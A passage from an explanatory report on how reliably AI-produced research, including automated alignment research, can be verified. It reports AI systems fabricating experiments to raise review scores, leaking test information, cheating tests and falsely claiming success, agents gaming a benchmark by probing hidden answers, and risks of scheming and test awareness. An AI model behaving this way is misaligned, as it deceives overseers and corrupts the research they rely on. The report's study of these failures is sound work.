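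Even with full access, false alarms would be a problem. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, an auditor with these overall rates would flag 78 of the faulty papers but also 270 sound ones, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

### What human experts found

No study appears to have planted errors in AI-written papers and counted how many human reviewers found. In the nearest equivalent, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten published, human-written psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. An AI scientist system leaves the same kind of gap when it replaces a dataset without reporting the change.

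Human experts have graded AI-written papers without planted errors, however.

#### Reviews with access to code and logs

In the largest such exercise, Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers with peer review experience to review the FARS papers, and 55 of them wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results, which they were given. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptance, the average rating was 3.17 and no reviewer gave more than 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6.

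Reviewers reported a violation of research integrity in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Many more reviews described a problem of this type without calling it a violation. A language model sorted the reviewers' comments into categories, of which these were among the most serious:

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews that also reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or hidden bad results | 64 | 22 |
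| Numbers that contradict each other | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

Tang and colleagues write that the most serious errors were "reliably caught". Their data can't show this, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained. The table does show that reviewers usually treated a fabrication as serious when they noticed one. However, reviewers did not always notice the same problems. One of the better papers received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its reviews raised concerns about integrity.

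Reviewers reported violations in 44% of reviews that rated a paper 0 but in only 2% of those that rated it 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. But reviewers may also have lowered their rating after finding a violation, or checked the code less carefully when they liked a paper, just as Leopold's reviewers found fewer errors in a paper with a positive result. Two of Tang's reviewers were also developers of FARS, so the group was not entirely independent.

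Smaller checks have found similar problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises Beel, Kan and Baumgart's evaluation of the first AI Scientist. Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

#### A system that starts from a published paper

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave their system the easier job of improving a published method, and supplied the method's paper and code. They used the system to produce 18 papers based on three published ones, picked the three that seemed best and compared them line by line with the code and results. They found no invented citations and no method that leaked test data. But the papers overinterpreted their figures and described additional experiments that the system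 had never run, although its instructions forbade this.

The invented experiments appeared in supporting analyses, which a reader would be less likely to check than the main results. During development, Miyai and colleagues saw how this can happen when the system revised its drafts in response to comments from an automated reviewer. If the comments included a request for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, the system often made up the results, and its review score rose.

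They also caught an error that only someone who knew the field was likely to recognise. One of the published methods distinguishes images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. The standard test code processes images in batches, each containing only one of the two types. The system wrote code that adjusted every image using the average of its batch. That average differed between familiar and unfamiliar batches, so the adjustment gave away information about which type an image was. In real use, the two types would be mixed and this information would not be available. The error is a form of leakage, much like the normalisation that marked types of cancer in the tumour study. According to Miyai and colleagues, a human expert sees at once that the adjustment is wrong, but the system kept arriving at such solutions because they improved its score.

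#### More favourable gradings

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts assessed 20 papers on medical AI without knowing which came from an AI system. They rated the AI-written papers about as highly as papers from established conferences in the field. *Camyla* (2026) is a system for research on medical images. Reviewers placed its papers between the first and second tiers of published work, but they read structured summaries instead of the full papers.

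Both groups judged what a paper or summary presented. The FARS reviewers and Miyai and colleagues compared papers with code and results, and were much more critical. Access to code and results may not fully explain the difference, since the systems and fields also differed, but Luo's results suggest that access matters too.

Research ideas can also seem better before they are carried out than after. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to compare ideas from language models with ideas from human researchers. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, the experts found the AI ideas novel but less feasible, and the AI ideas fell further behind once people had carried them out. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* also reports that finished work based on the AI ideas was less attractive than work based on human ideas.

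### How these errors compare with human ones

Human researchers make many of the same errors, such as choosing results by their test scores, comparing a new method with weak baselines and overinterpreting figures. The main difference in kind is that AI scientist systems sometimes report experiments they never ran or replace the dataset without saying so. A human who did this would usually be committing fraud, but an AI system can do it without intending to deceive, for instance because a reviewer asked for a result that did not exist. Reviewers normally assume that researchers did what they say they did, but Tang and colleagues told their reviewers not to assume this.

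It is much harder to say whether AI systems or human scientists make more errors. FARS reviewers reported integrity violations in 28% of papers, and Khan and colleagues found errors in 87% of EEG papers, but these rates aren't comparable because the reviewers were looking for different things. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers human and AI papers with their code and count the same kinds of errors in both. The medical study mixed human and AI papers, but its experts scored quality and did not count errors.

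Weak research is probably harder to recognize from the writing when an AI wrote the paper. Careless human researchers often write careless papers, which warns the reader. The FARS papers scored higher for presentation (2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00), so their presentation was a poor guide to the quality of the research.

AI systems can record every step they take, including the analyses they abandon, which human researchers rarely do. An auditor with the logs can see, for example, whether a system tried 30 methods and reported only one. Errors in AI research could therefore be easier to find than errors in human research, if developers release the logs and someone has time to read them.

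### More papers than people can check

Reviewing the FARS papers took longer than writing them. The system finished a paper about every two and a half hours. The volunteers worked for about three weeks and left 26 of the 166 papers without a review. In the medical trial that measured reviewing time, a review took just under two hours on average. At that rate, three reviews of every FARS paper would have taken about 1,000 hours, more than twice as long as the system ran, and checking the code properly would have taken much longer.

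Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that journals assume authors have checked their own work before reviewers see it. When a researcher's agents produce more than the researcher can read, nobody has done that first check. They cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

The strain is visible at arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports how many papers it received in three Septembers:

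| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit and that submissions in the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

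The cap is evidence of strain on screening by arXiv's moderators, who do not referee papers. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, but many authors use such tools for part of their work, so AI scientist systems did not necessarily write the additional papers. Conferences that referee papers are also under pressure. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR, whose workshop reviewed The AI Scientist's papers, handled 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting.

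Avasthi objects that, under the cap, how much science enters the record depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The cap may also be easy to avoid, since the blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the author who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns. A cap on submissions also does not make the remaining papers more reliable.

#### A model of careless reviewing

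Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how volume could make reviewing worse. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on superficial signs. If *x* is the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance and *y* is the share of quick reviews, then

advantage of aiming for acceptance = α + βy

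advantage of reviewing quickly = γ + κx

Here α and γ are the advantages when everyone else is careful. β measures how much quick reviews help authors who aim for acceptance, and κ measures how much those authors add to the reviewers' workload. People gradually move to whichever choice benefits them more.

If, for example, α and γ are both −1 and β and κ are both 2, each advantage turns positive when the other group's share passes one half. If both shares start below one half, they fall towards zero and careful work prevails. If both start above it, they rise towards one, and no single author or reviewer gains by returning to careful work. A large increase in papers that take little effort to produce could move a field from the first case to the second. Liu and colleagues have not estimated these numbers for any real conference, so the model describes a risk and is not a prediction.

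### Whether newer systems do better

Most of the studies above tested systems built on models that are now old. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 write its code with o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Miyai and colleagues object that the first version of Luo's study covered only early systems without modern coding agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue more generally that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

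There is some direct evidence of improvement. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models and found that newer models wrote better papers, as judged by the team's own automated reviewer. However, that reviewer accepted 52% of recent papers that a conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%. A reviewer this lenient might give higher scores for better writing as much as for better research. Miyai and colleagues found that a higher automated score did not always mean a more accurate paper. For one of their three topics, they chose a paper that scored 6 over papers that scored 6.25 and 6.50 because it contained fewer invented numbers and claims.

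Better design also removes some errors. When Miyai and colleagues had software convert results into tables, the system made far fewer errors copying numbers. FARS plans which experiment supports each claim before it writes, then checks the numbers against the original results. Its reviewers still described fabricated results in 21 reviews.

In the best recent result, Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the output they had checked from their agents. This is encouraging, but they had checked only part of the output, and the work was mostly theoretical, with some proofs that a computer could verify. Coding mistakes and miscopied numbers will probably become rarer as models improve. It is less clear whether errors that raise the score a system is trying to improve, like the batch adjustment, will also become rarer. Miyai and colleagues expect those errors to persist even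 with better coding agents.

Newer systems document their work better in some ways but not in others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 research systems. The developers of 83% had released code, a far higher share than among the papers on COVID-19 imaging, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The pattern was the same among the 22 systems built in the era of language models. Some much older systems were easier to check. The Robot Scientist, which began running yeast experiments about two decades ago, recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in a form that other software could read.

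## Why alignment research may be harder to verify

AI companies also want to automate research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Alignment researchers test whether models are honest, study what happens inside them, and look for training methods that make them behave better. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), roughly 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, a small fraction of all AI researchers. If AI systems take over the work of making AI more capable, human safety researchers could fall far behind. The companies therefore plan to have each generation of AI systems help make the next one safe.

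AI systems already do part of this work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of how models behave in tests.

### The case that checking is easier than producing

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which Leike wrote when he was at OpenAI, explains why he thought the plan could work. He argued that people only need an AI system that can make faster progress on aligning a superintelligence than they can, rather than having to work out how to do it themselves. They can then concentrate on checking the system's work, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. In 2026 Leike described the goal as a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that people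 trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects researchers to understand what a human-level system is doing, since it would be working in their own field.

Leike's principle fits many activities. A football fan can see which team is winning without being able to play, and solutions to many mathematical problems take far less work to check than to find. Leike thinks academic research fits too. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews of it take about 12. Yet when the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, their accept-or-reject decisions matched for only 77% of the papers.

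That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still have agreed on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, for instance about a well-written paper whose leakage is visible only in the code. The experiments with planted errors measured accuracy more directly, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers found only about a quarter to a third of the errors in papers from their own field.

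Leike himself gives counterexamples to his principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Buyers can't tell what a nutritional supplement contains without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. A reader who has only the text of a machine learning paper faces a similar problem. The principle applies better when the reader also has the code and data. Mignan and Broccardo used a single neuron to match the aftershock network, with far less effort than DeVries and colleagues had needed to build it. Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for example when someone has to judge a program without running it.

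He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, research done only by humans would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else. This is a good reason to hope that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but it is not evidence that it is.

Leike suggests that if AI systems turn out to have poor judgement about which research is worthwhile, we could let them try many things, filter the results, and have them replicate the most interesting ones many times. Machine learning science gives reasons for caution about both steps. Filtering by test score favours lucky results, and rerunning an analysis that contains leakage reproduces the inflated result. Replication would help if each attempt changed something that could be wrong, such as the data or the measurement method.

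### Tasks with no clear test of success

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan could fail even if AI systems make only honest mistakes. The four researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Agent N works with human researchers to estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not pursuing hidden goals. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. An error in any of these estimates could lead people to deploy a dangerous system while believing it was safe.

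Bowkis and colleagues start their argument from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, but people may still judge it well. For example, people can easily see whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard to write down how they do it. The problem lies with hard-to-supervise tasks, which also lack a clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think many research judgements are of this kind, and give the example of the physicists who believed for much of the 19th century that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

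Machine learning papers combine crisp and fuzzy tasks. Calculating an AUC is crisp, but deciding whether it supports the scientific claim can be fuzzy, as the dispute over how to define sepsis showed. Even so, most known errors were hard to notice but fairly easy to confirm. Once someone had the code, they could correct the faulty step and see how much of the result remained. Errors on hard-to-supervise tasks may also be hard to confirm. It is hard to know how common such errors already are in machine learning science, because critics mostly publish errors they can demonstrate.

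#### Proxies in place of the target

Alignment research relies especially heavily on fuzzy judgements. Researchers cannot safely test directly whether an advanced system would cause serious harm, because the test would have to give it the chance to do so. They therefore measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately given a fault. Then they have to judge how relevant the results are to the system they are worried about.

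Medical researchers use proxies too. A network's accuracy on held-out X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data is a proxy for its accuracy elsewhere, and Zech and colleagues showed how misleading it can be. But they could test their network on X-rays from Indiana. For an AI system more capable than any before it, the equivalent test happens only when the system is deployed.

Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but he thinks much alignment research can avoid them because it has measurable goals. In automated auditing, for example, one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result. AI systems can work to improve such a score, though *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of systems that did so, cautions that its results may not carry over to hard-to-supervise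 research. The measures also depend on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whoever runs such tests must choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what the model does. If AI agents later invent the measures too, a flaw in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

### Errors in combining evidence

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. No single experiment is likely to prove an AI system safe, so developers will combine many pieces of evidence, each somewhat uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, their term for covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten unrelated papers would.

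An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. They give it ten tests, and it passes them all. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming agent passes a working test half the time. Each test also has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case every agent passes it.

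If the assumptions behind the tests are unrelated, the chance that a scheming agent would do this is

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

If all ten tests rest on one shared assumption, it is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The probability that the agent is scheming is about 0.25% in the first case and 9.2% in the second, although each test is equally reliable in both. More tests of the same kind would not help much in the second case, because the probability cannot fall below about 9.1% while the shared assumption remains in doubt.

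People may not know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Asking an AI agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Scientists have made this mistake with machine learning findings. More than a dozen studies used the flawed data on microbes in tumours, so their results could agree without independently supporting the claim. Many of the papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from EEG also split their data in the same faulty way, and the systematic reviews overlooked the error.

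### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers face the same fuzzy tasks and also make errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to identify. The record of human machine learning science offers a partial test of each.

#### Optimisation for approval

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. When raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, this training rewards answers that look correct. As a result, the errors that remain are mostly ones that people don't notice. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

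Ordinary review has some of this effect. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, about 90% of the errors left after three reviews would be hard. Training on reviewers' ratings has a stronger effect because the model learns to produce more work like the work that passed review.

Machine learning research by humans supports this reason well. Leakage inflates the score that authors hope will be high, and the reviewers in Leopold's study were less critical of a positive result. Miyai and colleagues built an AI system that raised its review score by inventing experiments.

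The record can't show that AI systems are worse than human scientists in this respect. Human scientists also write for approval, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, and no experiment has compared how often the same reviewers miss each group's errors. The current AI errors they cite are often easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded, but the figures suggest that pressure to succeed can produce false results when honest success is impossible.

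#### Unfamiliar mistakes

AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, leaking the test's purpose to the model under test, which can read the filename. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognize a test in ways a human reviewer would not check.

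Unfamiliar errors in machine learning science have sometimes been harder to catch and sometimes easier. The pneumonia network's shortcut was to recognise the hospital, which was harder to notice partly because radiologists do not diagnose patients that way. In the cancer study, the strangeness of the result exposed the error, because critics noticed microbes that do not live in humans. Strange mistakes may therefore be easier to catch than ordinary ones when they appear somewhere people look, and harder when they are buried in code. AI scientist systems made a mistake of this buried kind when they replaced a dataset without reporting it.

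#### Correlated work

Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods are likely to share blind spots. A comment under *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by one model or a few closely related ones would lose this protection.

The cancer and aftershock cases support the point about outside critics. But many EEG researchers repeated the same mistakes despite their diversity. Human scientists copy methods, reuse datasets and learn from the same textbooks, so their errors are far from independent.

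No study described here measures whether the errors of AI agents are more correlated than this, though it is plausible that they are for copies of one model. One answer is that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time, and can change the agents' instructions when they see a repeated mistake. That works only for mistakes they recognise, and in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors often got the same cases wrong as their AI assistant.

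#### Volume

AI agents can produce far more research than people, which means more errors in total and less time to check each paper. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that a larger body of evidence will contain more complicated correlations.

The number of papers is already straining peer review, as the FARS reviews and arXiv's cap on submissions showed. But most of the errors in human-written machine learning papers got through review without such a high volume of submissions, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the planted errors even in single manuscripts. Limiting the number of papers would give reviewers more time to use the code and logs, but they might still fail to recognise what was wrong.

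#### Arguments humans cannot follow

A method for aligning a superintelligence might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. Bowkis and colleagues write that people would then be unable to identify errors at all.

The history of machine learning in science does not test this claim. Scientists have often used models they couldn't interpret, but their arguments were simple. If a model predicted well on new cases, they concluded that it had learned something real. Critics who found faults, such as the false signal from a crustacean virus, could explain them in a few sentences.

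People can sometimes trust a computer-checked proof without following every step. This helps only with claims that someone can state formally, and people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they need it to mean. For example, a theorem prover cannot determine whether an honesty test is a good proxy for how an AI system will behave when it has more power.

### Whether the error shows up in time

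Science usually recovers from bad judgements because later data contradict them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well in physics but less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. They argue that in alignment, the data that expose an error could come from a dangerous system that has already been deployed.

A note from a colleague on their team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes the problem as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct way to test a new drug is to give it to patients, but they may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but much less informative. Researchers who want to make AI more capable have good intermediate options. For example, they could train a trading system on virtual money, then real money, and learn from each loss. Alignment researchers may have no comparable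 series of steps that leads safely to the system they care about.

The comparison with machine learning science is weakest on the time available for correction. A false finding about tumours wasted other researchers' time and misled readers, but *Nature* could still retract it after four years and three months. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic released new models in May, September and November 2025. At that pace, a company would release a dozen or more generations of models in the time it took to retract one paper. AI systems could also speed up the search for errors, but the cancer study shows that a correction can arrive long after others have built on the mistake.

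A language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas an X-ray looks the same whether or not someone is testing a diagnostic program on it. Leike reports that his team found and removed a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. He concludes that test awareness had a fairly minor effect on measured progress, though he can speak only for Anthropic's models.

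In other respects, alignment research is easier to verify. An AI developer can create thousands of new test situations and try them on a model overnight, whereas political scientists studying civil wars have only one history and can't rerun it. The developer also has all the code and logs, which most reviewers of scientific papers don't have.

How much this helps depends on how similar successive AI systems are. Leike expects many incremental improvements on the way to an automated researcher, so people can adapt their safeguards as they go. If he is right, tests on one generation are reasonable evidence about the next. Bowkis and colleagues worry that methods which work on models weaker than humans may fail on stronger ones. Evidence from machine learning science supports caution but doesn't settle the question. Models have often failed when new cases differed from old ones, and researchers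 had to test them on the new cases to find out.

### Replies to Bowkis and colleagues

Readers who replied to the paper mostly accepted that the problem exists but disagreed about its size and form. One objected that the paper overstates the danger of false confidence, because people who know that AI research contains errors, but not where, will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, and anyone who stays close to their earlier opinion is responding sensibly to poor evidence.

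This is partly convincing. The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers knew that an AI system had written them and gave them low ratings. But the experiments with clinicians and radiologists showed that people do not reliably discount faulty machine output. A general discount also needs to be the right size. In the ten-test example, someone who knew that each test had a 10% chance of being worthless would still arrive at 0.25% instead of 9.2% if they missed the shared assumption.

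Another reply came from someone who works on verifying physical AI systems such as robots. Engineers in that field measure which situations they have tested and search systematically for kinds of situation they have missed. This turns part of a vague judgement about safety into something they can count. The same person conceded that the method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence and can't establish whether a proxy is relevant.

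Another criticism was that the paper focuses on evidence within an existing framing of the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the chance of loans defaulting together from data covering a period when house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but the overall position was disastrously wrong, and better methods of combining the models might not have helped. This criticism adds to the paper's argument more than it refutes it. As with the kidney disease models, the calculations may be perfect while the fault lies in what someone decided to count as prediction.

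### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a more hopeful account, based on the fact that people seldom judge work by its content alone. A reader evaluating a string theory textbook can examine its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, and can also ask who wrote it and how others reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation. People usually combine the two. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi because the suspect seems unable to invent it, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove nothing, because a superintelligence could invent it.

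Similarly, a high AUC is good evidence of a real effect only if the analysis could not easily have produced it without that effect. Gihawi and colleagues showed that the cancer analysis could easily produce a high AUC without a real effect, by running it on samples and microbes with no reads at all. A negative control therefore lets someone evaluate a process without being able to judge each prediction.

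Carlsmith thinks the checks that work for human research may be too weak for AI research because people have less evidence about the process that produced it. Colleagues usually have good reason to believe that a human researcher is trying to do good work, but this is harder to know about an AI system. He thinks people could learn this by studying how models behave. For example, if they can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the easier level and see whether it also does well on the harder one. Success would be some evidence about how the model does on problems too difficult for people to check.

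Good intentions did not prevent errors in machine learning science, however. The civil war papers came from serious researchers and passed review at leading journals. Showing that an AI system is trying to do good research would rule out one source of error, but not leakage, shortcuts or overfitting. Knowing in detail what the system did, as in the audit with logs by Luo and colleagues, is more useful for finding those problems. There is also no accepted standard for the system itself. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

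Carlsmith's optimism also depends on the kind of research. Work is easiest to evaluate when the aim is to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with experiments or mathematics. He puts much of alignment research in this group, including experiments on whether training a model not to state bad intentions removes the bad behaviour or only hides it. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people can do little except think and argue, and experts often disagree for a very long time.

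Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating normal science fairly strong. That is true over decades, largely because later experiments catch errors. But machine learning findings are mostly normal science in his sense, and reviewers often failed to catch their errors before publication. This short-term record matters more for a safety assessment that developers must act on within months. Even if the studies behind such an assessment are empirical, Carlsmith regards combining them into an accurate estimate of risk as at least partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues also identify this step as a weak point.

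Carlsmith's other reasons for hope are practical. Biologists, product designers and AI companies all need reliable ways to evaluate AI work, so there will be money to develop them, though he warns that solutions from other fields might come too late. Developers also don't need to evaluate superhuman research at first, because research at the level of the best human experts would already help a great deal. Above all, he expects AI systems to become good at empirical alignment research first, and thinks people could then use them to improve the evaluation of everything else. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch them.

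## Ways to verify AI-produced research and what each depends on

Suppose that a share *e* of an AI system's research outputs is flawed. Human reviewers reject a share *d* of the flawed outputs, which is their detection rate, and wrongly reject a share *f* of the sound ones. Then

flawed share of accepted work = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table uses invented inputs to illustrate the formula. In every row, 30% of the outputs are flawed before review (e = 0.30).

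| Detection rate (d) | Sound work wrongly rejected (f) | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 27% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 88% | 5% | 5% |

If 30% of outputs are flawed, reviewers who catch half of the flawed ones reduce the flawed share of accepted work to 18%. They would have to catch about 88% to reduce it to 5%, but the *BMJ*'s reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. Being stricter doesn't help if reviewers reject more sound work without catching more errors. As the third row shows, a larger share of the work they accept is then flawed.

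How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each independently catches half of the flawed outputs, and either can reject an output, together they catch 75% and the flawed share of accepted outputs falls to about 11%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, the detection rate stays at 50%. The flawed share then rises slightly, to 19%, because the second reviewer also rejects some sound work.

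AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and ran one review program with six different language models. Each model found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, fewer than 1% of the errors would have been missed by all six, but 16.7% were.

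Shared errors also do more harm after acceptance, because results with the same flaw seem to confirm one another.

Developers can try to improve on these figures by replacing the reviewer's judgement with a measurement or a proof, or by having AI help reviewers. They can also try to find out the detection rate.

### A benchmark as the judge

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. If it measures what researchers care about, they can judge a method by its score without following the reasoning behind the method. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 used benchmarks to judge alignment research done by AI agents.

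#### The first study and its loopholes

The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, appeared in April. It tackled a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, namely how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

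Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak model. They tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next. They worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing the prediction for a single test case, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up or down.

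These are mostly familiar faults. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test scores, which probably made the 0.97 too high. Some of the shortcuts also passed a test on different data because the same patterns held there, a known weakness of external validation. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, small enough to be chance.

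#### A stricter test

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described a test that was harder to game. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, with five agents working on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and describe it in writing before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model.

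On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on one benchmark.

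The table shows the best result for each behaviour, as Chen and colleagues report them.

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
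| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the prompt disguises it | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
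| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each behaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model talks to another and tries to provoke it into misbehaving.

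The agents also outscored human researchers. The team paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their methods covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so agents could still be useful for trying many methods even if their individual ideas were no better.

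#### How much depends on the choice of measure

The result depended on using several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two others that the agents had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

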